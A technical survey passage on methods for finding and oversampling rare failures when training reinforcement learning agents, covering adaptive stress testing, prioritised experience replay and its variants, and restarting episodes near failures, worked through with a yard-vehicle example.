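Adaptive stress testing makes the search itself a reinforcement learning problem. The agent under test stays fixed, and a second learning program, the adversary, controls the disturbances in its environment, such as gusts, sensor noise or the movements of a pedestrian. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, define its goal as finding the disturbances x₀, x₁, … that maximise

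∏ p(x_t | s_t), subject to the episode ending in a failure,

where p(x_t | s_t) is how likely disturbance x_t is in state s_t under natural conditions. They include likelihood because an adversary with a free hand can nearly always cause a failure. An oncoming car can swerve into the agent's lane at the last moment, and no driver could avoid it, but this tells the designer little about the agent.

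At each step the adversary receives log p(x_t | s_t) as its reward. If the episode ends in failure, the adversary also receives a fixed bonus, usually zero. If the episode ends safely, it receives −d, where d is the miss distance, a measure of how far the agent was from failing. Adding log probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so among paths that end in failure, the most likely one has the highest total reward. The miss distance penalty is smaller for nearer misses, which guides the adversary toward failure before it has caused one.

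These terms need scaling. Suppose one crash in the yard requires a 1-in-1,000 gust followed by a 1-in-10 skid, and another requires ten sideways nudges in a row, each with a probability of 1 in 4. The first crash scores −9.2 and the second −13.9, so the adversary should learn to cause the first. But an uneventful crossing that clears the wall by 2 metres scores about −2, higher than either crash, so the adversary would learn to avoid failures. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2020) prevents this by adding a large penalty to any episode that ends without a failure. The penalty is 10,000 in its cart-pole example.

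Lee and colleagues tested a prototype of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. The software did not expose its internal state, so the adversary chose the seeds of the simulator's random number generator and returned to earlier moments by replaying the same seeds. They searched 100 encounters between two aircraft, with starting positions that made a near collision likely, and found near collisions in 18. In several, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds that the simulated pilot took to respond to the first instruction. Developers can use this finding. Other cases required a pilot who first manoeuvred against the instruction, which pilots do not normally do, or a fast turn combined with a steep descent, which is very rare in operation, so the likelihood term did not exclude every implausible case. In the other 82, either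 no near collision was possible or the search missed it.

Koren and colleagues argue that the most likely failure is useful partly because it puts an upper bound on the likelihood of every other failure. But the bound applies only to individual sequences of disturbances. A thousand sequences that are each half as likely as the top one are together 500 times as likely, so the overall failure rate can be far higher than the bound. The bound also holds only if the search has found the true maximum, and Koren and colleagues warn that it can get stuck at a local one. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) reports that deep reinforcement learning found failures that were more likely than those found by Monte Carlo tree search, the method that Lee and colleagues used, so tree search had missed the most likely failure in those tests. The likelihoods are also only as accurate as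 the simulator's models of pilots, pedestrians and weather.

### Starting from what makes the task hard

Prior Random Testing, a method from Lin and colleagues, uses the designer's knowledge of which starting conditions make a task difficult, and needs neither a training log nor a reward. In cart-pole, these conditions are a fast-moving cart and a tilted pole, at the edges of the allowed range. The method tests such values early, then picks the values farthest from any earlier test. On a scale from 0 to 1, with tests already at 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7, the next test goes at or near 1, which is 0.3 from its nearest neighbour, and the one after that goes near 0.5. With several dimensions, the method sets one at a time, starting with the one that has the largest gap. If the hardest value lies in the middle of a range, the designer can prioritize that value instead.

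They tested four agents that each failed between 56 and 226 times in 100,000 random tests, and repeated every search 20 times.

| Average tests to first failure | Prior Random Testing | Random testing | Best reward-guided method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cart-pole | 63 | 492 | 1,617 |
| Lunar Lander | 70 | 533 | 567 |
| Mountain Car | 444 | 2,177 | 96 |
| Humanoid | 525 | 1,261 | 1,117 |

In cart-pole, where all successful episodes earn the same reward, every reward-guided method did worse than random testing. By contrast, in Mountain Car, where a weak car has to rock its way out of a valley, low rewards surrounded the failures and guided one of these methods directly to them, while the designers' guess about the hardest start was slightly wrong.

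The humanoid result is weaker than it looks. The advantage over two of the reward-guided methods was not statistically significant. The humanoid also failed 112 times in 100,000 tests, so random testing should need about 893 tests on average to find a failure. The 1,261 it needed in the experiment were probably partly due to bad luck.

Prior Random Testing found failures about 2 to 8 times faster than random testing, while Uesato and colleagues' predictor found them roughly 200 to 3,100 times faster. The methods were tested on different agents, so the numbers are not directly comparable, but a designer who has a log of training failures should probably use the predictor. Prior Random Testing makes more sense when no such log is available.

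### Harvesting failures from a fixed policy

Training on failures requires a way to return to them, and a list of bad starting conditions may not be enough. In *FailPoint-X*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) built a collection of failed runs that any policy can resume partway through. They took one fixed policy, a model that controls a simulated robot arm from camera images and written instructions, and ran it on ten families of household tasks at up to five levels of difficulty. A run counted as a failure if the robot had not finished within 1.5 times the average length of a human demonstration. They saved the complete simulator state during the runs, and each time they restarted from a held-out failure, they checked that the restored state exactly matched the recorded one.

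Training and testing used separate blocks of random seeds, assigned before any runs began. The final collection has 245 failures for training and 384 for testing, all from the same task configurations, so the test measures recovery in new runs of familiar tasks.

It is often unclear when a failure began, so an annotator marked a short interval, usually 10 to 40 frames, that contained the onset of each one. For training failures, a human operator then took control from each of ten random frames in the interval and tried to complete the task. This produced 2,400 successful recoveries from 240 of the failures. For testing, every policy restarted from the midpoint of the interval.

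The main experiment trained the policy to imitate the recoveries. On 240 held-out failures from the three easier levels, the retrained policy recovered 51.9 per cent of the time, compared with 22.2 per cent for the original policy and 22.5 per cent for a policy given the same amount of extra training on ordinary demonstrations. The improvement therefore came from the recovery data, not longer training.

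The same policy's success rate from normal starts fell from 43.9 to 14.0 per cent, partly because the robot had copied the operator's slower movements and often ran out of time. Mixing recoveries and ordinary demonstrations in equal parts raised normal success to 27.5 per cent but lowered recovery to 45.3 per cent. Li, Yan and colleagues treat the results from normal starts as exploratory, and they used one starting policy, one operator and one training run per method. Still, the drop is large enough that recovery alone is not an adequate measure of training on failures.

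These failures were also easy to collect, because the original policy failed more than half the time. If an agent fails once in 10,000 episodes, collecting 629 failures just by running it would take more than six million episodes. For such an agent, a designer would have to combine this kind of restorable storage with one of the search methods.

### Choosing which failures to use

The objective determines whether to look for the most likely failures or the worst. Standard adaptive stress testing treats all failures alike and looks for the most likely, which suits an objective that limits the failure rate. For expected return, a failure matters in proportion to its probability times its penalty. Suppose the yard vehicle scrapes a bollard in 1 crossing in 1,000, with a penalty of 50, and crashes on ice in 1 in 10,000, with a penalty of 20,000. Scrapes then lower the expected return per crossing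 by 0.05 and crashes lower it by 2, but a search by likelihood alone would return the scrape. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020) changes the adversary's reward to include severity as well as likelihood.

Training needs a variety of failures because practising many versions of one crash may not fix the others. In Lin and colleagues' tests, one method generated variations of the first failure it found. In cart-pole, it collected many failures but missed a whole group in another part of the range. *The Pursuit of Diversity* (2025) similarly criticizes Indago for seeking only as many failures as possible, and proposes a search that also rewards differences between them. Even a varied collection does not show how common each failure is. Of the searches described here, only Uesato and colleagues' estimator comes with importance weights, so a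 designer who trains on failures from the other searches has to estimate separately how often those failures occur naturally.

Unavoidable failures teach the agent nothing useful. If the ice is so bad that the yard vehicle crashes at any speed, the episode gives no reason to prefer one speed over another, but its penalty still adds noise to the gradient. Uesato and colleagues took the humanoid's starting poses from runs in which another agent had stayed upright. Lin and colleagues checked that other agents could pass the tests that theirs failed. In FailPoint-X, the human operator succeeded in 88.8 per cent of attempts, which shows that most of the failures were recoverable. Lee and colleagues offer a version of adaptive stress testing that runs a second system under the same random seeds and searches for cases where only the system under test fails. This also excludes avoidable failures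 that both systems share. Unavoidable crashes should still count when the designer measures how often the agent fails, because they will happen in use.

The designer should hold some failures out of training from the start, as FailPoint-X does with its separate seeds. Splitting the failures afterwards is riskier if a search produced them, since near-copies of one crash can end up in both the training and test sets. A held-out set also goes out of date, because it contains the old policy's failures and the new policy may fail elsewhere. Uesato and colleagues' driving agents passed every old failure that the test could contain but still crashed on other tracks. After training, the designer needs to run the search again on the new agent.

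## Replaying stored failures more often

Once the agent has failed a few times, the easiest way to oversample those failures is to store them and train on them repeatedly. This needs no control over the environment, so it works on a real robot as well as in a simulator, but the algorithm must be able to learn from old data. The policy gradient described earlier uses episodes from the current policy, so researchers usually combine replay with algorithms that learn an action value, Q(s, a), which estimates the return from taking action a in state s and acting well afterwards. These algorithms can improve the estimate with data from any policy.

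### How prioritised replay works

The agent saves each step as a transition (the state, action, reward and next state) and keeps recent transitions in a replay buffer. DQN, a program that learned to play Atari video games, kept the last million. After every four new transitions, it drew 32 at random from the buffer and used them to update its action values, so it replayed each transition eight times on average. This reuses failures without oversampling them, because they make up the same share of the draws as of the buffer.

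Schaul, Quan and colleagues (2015), in *Prioritized Experience Replay*, replaced the uniform draw with one that favours large temporal-difference errors, on the assumption that the agent can learn most where its prediction was furthest off. Their method repeats these steps:

1. Store each new transition with the highest priority so far, so that the agent is likely to train on it soon.
2. Draw transition i with probability P(i) = uᵢ^α / Σₖ uₖ^α, where uᵢ is its priority.
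3. Compute its temporal-difference error δᵢ and multiply the update by the weight wᵢ = (1/(N·P(i)))^β, where N is the number of transitions in the buffer. Dividing all weights by the largest one ensures that they only ever shrink an update.
4. Reset the priority to |δᵢ| + ε, where ε is a small constant that keeps every transition's probability above zero.

The exponent α sets how strongly sampling favours large errors, from 0 (uniform) to 1 (in proportion to the error). The exponent β sets how much of the resulting distortion the weights remove, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). Schaul and colleagues used α = 0.6 and raised β steadily from 0.4 to 1 during training. A second version ranks the transitions by error and uses 1/rank as the priority, so the largest error gets the same priority however large it is.

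"Prioritized Experience Replay" introduced the idea with an artificial task, the Blind Cliffwalk. The agent moves along a chain of n states. In each state, one action leads to the next state and the other ends the episode, and only the end of the chain gives a reward. Random actions get there with probability 2⁻ⁿ, or 1 in 65,536 for a chain of 16. The buffer then contains one rewarding transition among a great many from which the agent learns nothing new. When an oracle always chose the most useful transition to replay, the speed-up over uniform replay grew exponentially with the length of the chain. Prioritising by temporal-difference error, which needs no oracle, also cut the number of updates by a large factor. Once the agent has learned the value of the last state, the step before it has the largest error, so the value spreads back along the chain.

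The rare event in the Cliffwalk is a success, and nothing in the task is random. Once the agent has learned a transition, the error on it is zero and the agent replays other transitions instead. Slipping on invisible ice is a failure the agent can't predict, so the error on those transitions doesn't settle at zero, even after the agent has learned how likely a slip is.

On Atari, prioritised replay beat uniform replay in 41 of 49 games. The median score rose from 48 to 106 per cent, on a scale where random play is 0 and human play is 100. With a later version of DQN, the median rose less, from 111 to 128 per cent over 57 games. These results were important at the time, but a program can raise its median score without making its rarest failures any rarer. The experiments also clipped every reward to between −1 and 1. In the yard, clipping would turn both 9 and 10 into 1, and a crash into −1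 whatever its penalty. The agent would then have no way to tell the two versions apart.

### What partial correction leaves behind

While β is below 1, the weights only partly undo the oversampling. An outcome with natural frequency p and replay frequency q gets the weight (p/q)^β, so its total influence on the value estimate is

q · (p/q)^β = p^β · q^(1−β).

Dividing an outcome's influence by the sum of the influences of all outcomes gives its effective frequency. Suppose ice has a natural frequency of 0.0001 but appears in 1 in 10 replayed fast crossings. With β = 0.4, ice has an influence of 0.0063 and dry ground 0.94, so the effective frequency of ice is 0.0067, about 67 times its natural frequency.

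| β | Effective ice frequency | Estimated return, fast (5,000 penalty) | Apparent better choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.1 | −491 | slow |
| 0.4 | 0.0067 | −23 | slow |
| 0.7 | 0.0008 | 5.9 | slow |
| 0.9 | 0.0002 | 8.99 | slow |
| 1 | 0.0001 | 9.5 | fast |

Driving fast is the right choice with this penalty, but the estimate does not favour it until β passes about 0.90. If β rises steadily from 0.4 to 1, that happens 84 per cent of the way through training. Schaul and colleagues argue that a small bias matters little before then, because the policy and its value estimates are still changing. That is reasonable when the bias is small, but in the yard the bias reverses the decision. By the time the correction is strong enough, the agent has been driving slowly for most of its training, and its buffer may hold few recent fast crossings.

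Even full correction (β = 1) only restores the frequencies in the buffer. If the designer filled the buffer from a simulator with ice in 1 in 10 episodes, full correction brings the effective frequency of ice back to 1 in 10, and a separate weight has to correct for the simulator's own oversampling of ice.

Chance also affects what the buffer holds. If a crossing takes 100 steps, a million transitions cover 10,000 crossings. Two crossings with ice are enough to make fast driving look worse than slow driving under the 5,000 penalty, and there is a 26 per cent chance that the buffer holds at least two. Replaying the stored crashes more often, with exact weights, reduces the noise from drawing small batches but not the noise in the buffer itself.

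Schaul and colleagues also report an experiment in which leaving out the correction helped. They removed 99 per cent of the examples of the digits 0 to 4 from a standard set of handwritten digits and trained a classifier with α = 1 and β = 0. It made fewer errors than one trained on uniform draws, and came close to one whose errors on the rare digits were multiplied by 100. But the test set kept all ten digits in their usual proportions, so the rare digits were far more common in the test than in training, whereas the yard vehicle will encounter ice at its natural frequency.

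### When a large error is only noise

In prioritised replay, the errors determine q, so the designer does not choose it directly. Suppose the estimate for driving fast has reached its correct value of 9.5. A dry run then has an error of 0.5 and a crash an error of about −5,010. Neither error can shrink, because nothing the vehicle observes distinguishes the two cases. With α = 1, crashes would still make up half of all replayed fast crossings. The share is the same for any gamble with two outcomes, because the errors above and below the true average cancel, so the few large errors add up to as much as the many small ones. With α = 0.6, crashes make up about 2.5 per cent, about 245 times their natural share, although the agent has nothing left to learn from them.

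If a camera could detect the frost, the same crash would be worth replaying, because the error could shrink. Schaul and colleagues recognised the difficulty and tried prioritising transitions by how much their error had changed since their last replay. This worked no better than prioritising by the error itself, but they noted that their games were nearly free of randomness, so the test could hardly have shown a benefit.

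Carrasco-Davis, Lee and colleagues (2025) demonstrate the problem in *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* with five slot machines that pay the same on average but differ in how much the payouts vary. Prioritising by error concentrated on the noisiest machine, neglected the steadiest, and produced worse estimates than methods that accounted for the noise. In a small maze with random rewards near the start and a large fixed reward at the end, error-based replay also kept replaying the squares with random rewards.

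Their alternative trains several value estimators at once and sets the priority to

½ log(1 + E/A),

where A is the estimated variance of the return that no amount of learning can remove. E is the squared distance between the average prediction and the transition's learning target, plus the disagreement among the estimators. On 57 Atari games, this gave a higher median score than error-based replay, including a version with the same set of estimators.

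The method handles evenly spread noise well, but not invisible ice. The distance in E uses the outcome stored in the buffer, and a crash lies about 100 standard deviations from the average fast return, whatever its penalty. Even if the estimators are accurate and agree with one another, the crash gets a priority of about 4.6, while a dry run gets one close to zero. The formula would therefore still replay crashes far too often in the yard.

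### ReaPER: discounting errors that rest on bad predictions

A temporal-difference error can also mislead because the prediction it is measured against is wrong. The learning target for most steps includes the agent's own estimate of what comes next. Pleiss, Sutter and Schiffer (2025), in *Reliability-Adjusted Prioritized Experience Replay*, argue that the agent should first correct its estimates for the end of an episode, because those for the earlier steps depend on them. Their method, ReaPER, gives step t the reliability

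Rₜ = 1 − (sum of |δ| over later steps) / (sum of |δ| over the whole episode)

and draws it in proportion to Rₜ^ω · |δₜ|^α, where ω sets how much reliability matters. The last step always has a reliability of 1, since its target is an observed reward and contains no estimate.

A crash that ends an episode therefore keeps its full priority. If the agent could have foreseen the crash, this gives a sensible order of learning. The agent first learns that the last step was bad. As that step's error shrinks, the steps before it become reliable enough to replay.

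If the ice is invisible, the prediction error at the crash never shrinks. For a three-step crossing with errors of 5, 5 and 5,000, ReaPER assigns reliabilities of 0.001, 0.002 and 1. Replay therefore keeps sampling the crash and almost never samples the stored steps before it, where the vehicle could have slowed down. ReaPER corrects for errors in the agent's predictions, not for randomness in the environment.

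In reported tests with 20 runs per task, ReaPER reached a set score in 17 per cent fewer steps than ordinary prioritised replay on Acrobot (swinging up a two-link arm), 21 per cent fewer on Lunar Lander and 33 per cent fewer on cart-pole. On ten Atari games, it beat ordinary prioritised replay in eight and tied in two, with a median peak score 23 per cent higher. The gap grew to 35 per cent in a version that hid part of the state. Peak score and steps to a set score both measure how quickly an agent becomes good, not how often a good agent fails. ReaPER also needs episodes that end, because otherwise it cannot compute the reliabilities properly.

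### The loss function decides how much a crash counts

The correction exponent alone does not determine what the agent learns from a replayed crash. The loss function, which converts an error into an update, matters just as much. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2020), in *An Equivalence between Loss Functions and Non-Uniform Sampling in Experience Replay*, prove that training on unevenly drawn transitions has the same average gradient as training on evenly drawn ones with a different loss. If the original loss is |δ|^τ, prioritised replay turns it into a loss proportional to

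|δ|^(τ + α − αβ).

The usual choice is squared error (τ = 2), which is minimised by the average. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.4, the exponent becomes 2.36, which gives extreme outcomes more influence than they have in the average. In the yard, the estimate for driving fast with the 5,000 penalty would settle at 4.3 instead of the correct 9.5. The exponent returns to 2 only when β reaches 1.

Many algorithms use the Huber loss instead, which is quadratic for errors up to 1 and linear beyond that. An error of 20,000 then changes the estimate no more than an error of 2. Fujimoto and colleagues recommend LAP, a scheme that combines the Huber loss with the priority max(|δ|^α, 1) and no weights. They point out that outliers affect this kind of loss less, but in a problem about rare failures, the outliers are the crashes. The table shows where each method's estimate for driving fast would settle if the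 buffer contained ice at its natural frequency.

| Method | 5,000 penalty | 20,000 penalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True average return | 9.5 | 8.0 |
| Squared error, uniform replay | 9.5 | 8.0 |
| Squared error, prioritised (α = 0.6, β = 0.4) | 4.3 | −12.9 |
| Huber loss, uniform replay | 9.9999 | 9.9999 |
| LAP (α = 0.6) | 9.98 | 9.96 |

Slow driving is worth 9 in every case. With partly corrected replay and squared error, the vehicle therefore learns to drive slowly under both penalties, which is the wrong choice under the smaller one. The Huber loss and LAP both lead it to drive fast whichever penalty applies. That is wrong under the larger penalty, where the vehicle would keep crashing while its value estimates looked stable. A designer who adopts a robust loss to stabilize training may remove most of the effect of oversampling without noticing.

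The same theorem provides an exact remedy, which is to draw transitions in proportion to |δ| and make every update the same size. The average gradient then points in the same direction as with squared error and uniform replay. When the estimate equals the true average, half the draws are crashes that push it down and half are dry runs that push it up by the same amount, so the updates cancel. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that this combination has the lowest variance of any with the same average gradient. However, steps of constant size can overshoot as the estimate nears its target, so LAP switches to squared error for small errors.

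In their experiments, ordinary prioritised replay lowered the average return of a strong algorithm on a simulated humanoid from 6,438 to 5,629, while LAP raised it to 7,856. Uniform replay with the matching loss did as well as LAP, so on that task the gain came from the loss and not from the choice of transitions. The choice of transitions did matter on Atari, where LAP beat ordinary prioritised replay in nine of ten games, but uniform replay with the matching loss did worse than ordinary prioritised replay in six. These experiments did not measure failures, but they are a good reason to distrust any comparison of replay schemes that holds the loss fixed.

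### Separate buffers for separate kinds of event

A more direct approach is to store failures in a separate buffer and take a fixed share of each batch from it. Early versions separated transitions with high rewards from the rest. In *Event Tables for Efficient Experience Replay*, Kompella, Walsh and colleagues (2022) also store the steps that led up to each event. The designer defines the events and the length of history to store, and a default table holds everything. The stored histories let value estimates spread back from the event to states where the agent can still influence it. The method made learning faster and steadier in small mazes and a realistic car-racing simulator. *Coachable Agents for Interactive Gameplay* (2026) describes game-playing agents that still use such tables, storing transitions when events such as damage occur, but their purpose is to balance styles of play.

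Most of the events that Kompella and colleagues use are desirable, such as reaching a goal or overtaking a car. They suggest adding bad events mainly to prevent forgetting. An agent that has learned to avoid crashes no longer produces examples of them, and its network can gradually forget how to avoid them. Storing old crashes in a table keeps them in the training data. Preventing forgetting may be the best argument for replaying failures, and it applies even after the agent has learned everything it can from them.

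Kompella and colleagues also describe how an event table can distort risk. Suppose an action has two equally likely outcomes, but only one counts as an event. The table then contains the action only with that outcome, so sampling from it makes the outcome look more likely than it is. In the yard, every fast crossing in the crash table ends in a crash. They derive a weight that corrects for this but warn that it may slow learning, and in their own mildly random tasks they relied on longer histories instead. Longer histories do not help when the event ends the episode, as a crash does, because the table still contains no safe crossings.

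*Stratified Experience Replay* (2021) avoids this distortion by first drawing a state-action pair, then drawing one of the outcomes the agent has observed after it. This replays rare pairs more often without changing the relative frequencies of the outcomes recorded for each pair. It helps with the blind corner by the loading dock but not with invisible ice, because icy and dry crossings look the same and so count as the same pair. The method also needs pairs to recur, which they rarely do when the state is a camera image.

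### Evidence from driving

*Distributional Soft Actor-Critic with Harmonic Gradient for Safe and Efficient Autonomous Driving* (Zhang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) reports collision rates for a driving system. Its replay scheme divides transitions into collisions, braking, leaving the permitted area and normal driving. The squared difference between the predicted value and its target determines each transition's weight and how often each type is sampled. The reward function subtracts an extra 100 for a collision and an extra 400 for leaving the area, and adds 12 for every step the vehicle keeps going.

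The new system had a lower collision rate throughout training than the algorithm it builds on, though Zhang and colleagues show this only as curves. The finished policy drove 600 kilometres in 50 new simulated scenarios without a collision. This is encouraging but weak evidence about rare failures, because zero collisions in 50 scenarios is compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a true collision rate as high as 6 per cent of such scenarios.

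The result is also weak evidence about replay. The paper credits the improvement to the system's main novelty, a way of combining the gradients for efficient driving and safety so that they conflict less. It includes no run in which only the replay scheme changes, so we can't tell how much the four event types contributed, if at all.

Other driving systems add explicit measures of danger to the priority. *Dynamic Residual Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Safety-Critical Scenarios Decision-Making* (2025) argues that error-based priorities replay dangerous moments too rarely. It instead samples by the time left before a collision, how narrowly two vehicles missed each other, and whether a dangerous event occurred. *Risk-Aware Human-in-the-Loop Framework with Adaptive Intrusion Response for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) combines the temporal-difference error with a score for near misses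 and a flag for moments when a human took over, and applies importance weights. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) keeps separate errors for reward and risk, because the risk cost is almost always near zero and ordinary replay would seldom show the agent higher values.

Near misses are worth replaying because they are more common than crashes and, as Liu and Feng noted, training needs them too. Choosing what to replay by a danger score keeps these moments in training, since the score stays high after the agent has learned to predict the outcome. But if the score ignores prediction error, the agent also keeps training on hazards it already handles well. And unless the samples are reweighted, the outcomes that tend to follow a dangerous moment will seem more common than they are.

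Dong and Guo (2025), in *Biased-Attention Guided Risk Prediction for Safe Decision-Making at Unsignalized Intersections*, use separate buffers and also train a collision-risk predictor whose output feeds into the reward. If collisions are more common in the predictor's training data than on the road, its probabilities will be too high and need correcting. Until they are corrected, the inflated risk affects the policy through both the reward and replay.

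### What a buffer of failures cannot provide

Replay can only repeat failures that have already happened, and none of the crashes that remained in Uesato and colleagues' driving agents had occurred during training. Changing α cannot add these crashes to the buffer, and raising the priority of known crashes leaves less of each batch for other experience.

Stored failures also become outdated. Schaul and colleagues observed that uniform replay mostly draws transitions from policies that are hundreds of thousands of updates out of date. If the environment has not changed, the reward and next state in an old transition are still valid and the agent can learn from them, but it may no longer encounter those situations. Storing failures in a separate table makes this worse as the agent improves. Crashes become rare, so new ones seldom replace the old, and the table still holds the mistakes of a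 much weaker agent.

An agent can also memorise the few failures it has. If a single stored crash fills a tenth of every batch of 32, the network trains on it about 3,200 times in 1,000 updates. It may learn to associate crashes with the shadows on the yard at that moment rather than with driving fast on frosty mornings. Schaul and colleagues recognised this risk in always replaying the largest error and introduced the random draw partly to avoid it. Importance weights reduce the effect of each repetition, but they do not add new examples of crashes.

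A stored transition records only what happened after the action the agent took. If a simulated car crashed, for example, the transition does not show whether braking two seconds earlier would have prevented the crash. To find out, the agent has to return to a point before the failure and try a different action.

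## Starting episodes from states near a failure

A restart method repeats four steps:

1. Save states during ordinary episodes, in a form from which the simulator can resume.
2. When an episode ends in failure, step back to a point where a different action could still have prevented it.
3. Start new episodes from that point with the current policy, and train on what happens.
4. Start the remaining episodes in the ordinary way, so that the agent keeps practising the whole task.

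One way to save a state is to copy everything in the simulator. For the robot arm in FailPoint-X, Li and colleagues stored the scene layout, the simulator state and the past actions, which they used to rebuild the internal state of the gripper's controller. The other way is to store only the random seed and the actions so far, then replay them, much as in the stress tests of ACAS X. This takes little memory, but every restart uses simulator time.

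### How far back to go

Suppose the yard vehicle hits the loading dock only after four mishaps in a row: it takes the corner too wide, meets a gust, starts to slide and brakes too hard. If each mishap has a 1 in 10 chance once the earlier ones have happened, the vehicle crashes once in 10,000 crossings. Restarting after the first mishap raises the chance of a crash to 1 in 1,000. Restarting after the third raises it to 1 in 10, and the agent can still decide how hard to brake. Restarting after the fourth always ends in a crash, and the agent has nothing left to decide.

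*VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) avoids that last kind of restart by going back some steps from each violation before restarting. Its verifier computes, step by step, every state that a policy can reach, and returns the regions that break a safety rule. In cart-pole, the method goes back 10 steps. In Mountain Car, it goes back the full 200 steps of an episode, because the failure only shows at the end and the mistake may have come at any time. Half of the training episodes start from the resulting regions and run only for the steps that remain. The method also trains a new value estimator from scratch, because the old one learned from episodes with different starting states.

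In cart-pole, this raised the average number of steps that the verifier could prove safe from 63.8 to at least 92.7, still well short of the required 200. Without these restarts, the same loop needed ten rounds to get as far as VESPA did in two. In Mountain Car, 53 of 60 runs turned an unsafe policy into one that provably reaches the goal from every allowed start. Both tasks are small and deterministic, which makes walking backwards much easier than it would be in a driving simulator.

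A designer who doesn't know when a failure began can spread restarts over the period leading up to it. In *BlinkMimic*, Chen (2026) trains a simulated humanoid to follow recorded human movements, and spreads the restarts for each failure over the second in which it happened and the ten seconds before. These stretches receive 15 per cent of all restarts. Chen counts failures of the policy as it will be deployed, without the noise and random variations of training, because counting failures under training conditions would put restarts in the wrong places.

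The reasoning is sensible, but the ablation shows no clear gain. Without this component, the three runs met the target slightly sooner on average but later failed 18 test episodes in total, compared with 9 when it was included. The ablated version also kept other restart rules, including one based on training failures, so we can't tell from it what would happen without any failure-driven restarts.

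### What a different start distribution does to the objective

Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, give the standard theory. Let D be the distribution of ordinary starts and μ the restart distribution, from which the designer draws starting states instead. A policy π then has two scores,

η_D(π) = average of V_π(s) over s drawn from D,
η_μ(π) = average of V_π(s) over s drawn from μ.

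The designer wants a high η_D, but its gradient weights each state by how often the current policy reaches it. States that the policy rarely reaches therefore contribute almost nothing to the gradient, even when the agent most needs to improve there. In a two-state example, an agent trained with ordinary gradient learning first learned to stay in one state, which cut the share of time it spent in the other from 20 per cent to about 1 in 10 million. Its reward then stayed flat for a very long time.

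Training on η_μ avoids this if μ is broad enough. Their algorithm, conservative policy iteration, repeatedly mixes a small share α of an improved policy π′ into the current one,

π_new = (1 − α)π + απ′,

and stops when it can find little further improvement. If no policy offers an average one-step improvement of ε or more over the states visited from μ, then

η_D(π*) − η_D(π) ≤ ε/(1 − γ)² · max over s of d*(s)/μ(s).

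Here π* is an optimal policy, and d*(s) is the discounted share of time it spends in state s after an ordinary start. Suppose the optimal policy spends 1 per cent of its time in some state. If 1 restart in 10,000 begins there, the ratio for that state is 100. If none does, the ratio is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee. *On the Convergence Rates of Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) states the same coverage condition for a finite ratio. *Convergence and Sample Complexity of First-Order Methods for Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that a better step size reduces the number of iterations from order 1/ε² to order 1/ε, but this result also relies on coverage.

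The bound supports broad restarts more than restarts from failures, because d* describes the states that a good policy visits. If the right policy is to drive slowly, a vehicle following it never slides towards the wall at full speed, so starting episodes from that slide does not improve the bound. Starting there does help if a gust can push even a careful vehicle into a slide. This suggests restarting no later than the last state before the failure that a competent policy might also visit.

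A policy that is optimal in every state maximises both scores. With a neural network of limited capacity, however, training may improve performance from restarts while making it worse from ordinary starts. Kakade and Langford suggest drawing starts from a mixture, (1 − β)μ + βD, to make improvement on both more likely, but they don't prove that this works. FailPoint-X's robot got much worse from ordinary starts after training on recoveries, which is a reason to consider the mixture.

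A designer can also correct for the restarts with importance weights. If the restarts only change the proportions among ordinary starting states, each episode gets the weight D(s)/μ(s), where D(s) is the ordinary probability of starting in state s and μ(s) is the probability used in training. But D(s) is zero for a state that occurs only in the middle of an episode, so this weight would discard every episode restarted there. The designer instead has to weight each decision by how often the current policy reaches its state from ordinary starts, divided by how often that state occurs in training.

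In the dock example, the vehicle reaches the third mishap in 1 crossing in 1,000. If half of all training episodes start there, decisions after that point get a weight of about 0.002, and decisions in the rest of an ordinary crossing get a weight of 2. The weighted averages then match those of ordinary crossings but draw on about 500 times as many examples of the dangerous moment. However, the weights depend on how often the vehicle reaches that point, which changes with every update and is hard to estimate in a complex task. Exact weights also bring back the tiny gradient at rarely reached states that Kakade and Langford wanted to avoid, although with less noise.

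### Restarting where the agent could do better

*Safe Reinforcement Learning Through Regret and State Restorations in Evaluation Stages* (Gros, Müller and colleagues, 2025) presents RARE, a method that chooses restart states by estimating how much the agent could still improve in each one. RARE pauses training for evaluation every 10,000 episodes.

Between evaluations, RARE archives states where the value estimate disagrees with the reward and next estimate, or where the agent has seen little that is similar. It then thins the archive to a fixed size, keeping states that differ from one another, and runs the current policy many times from each archived state and each ordinary start. From the results it computes an estimated regret,

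R̂(s) = E_best(s) − E_π(s),

where E_π(s) is the current result, such as the probability of reaching the goal. E_best(s) is the best result from any earlier evaluation of a similar state, or 1 if there has been none.

One version, RAREID, starts episodes more often from high-regret states. The other, RAREPR, starts half its episodes from randomly chosen archived states and uses regret to set replay priorities, so the agent trains more on episodes that began in high-regret states. Both versions give ordinary starts less weight relative to archived states as the agent gets better at episodes with ordinary starts.

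Regret is a better basis than the failure rate for choosing start states when some failures are unavoidable. Gros and colleagues tested this on a racing map with narrow passages where even a perfect driver would often crash, because the command to accelerate sometimes has no effect. A version that used plain success rates trained too much beyond those passages, and RAREID did clearly better than its counterpart without regret. But E_best comes from the agent's own record, so if the agent has always failed from a state and from similar ones, the estimated regret there drops to zero after the first evaluation, as it would if failure were unavoidable. A minimum priority ensures that the agent still gets some practice from such states.

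The experiments compared RARE with DQN, DQN plus prioritised replay, and Go-Explore, which returns to archived states that it has seldom visited. The first benchmark was Racetrack, where a car must cross a grid to the goal line without hitting a wall. On one map, DQN reached the goal with probability 0.50, Go-Explore with 0.65 and RARE with 0.74. RARE did about as well as the baselines on the simplest of the three main test maps and beat them on the other two. The second benchmark was a MiniGrid task with a door and moving obstacles. DQN never found the goal, with or without prioritised replay. Go-Explore did find it, and both versions of RARE performed better than Go-Explore.

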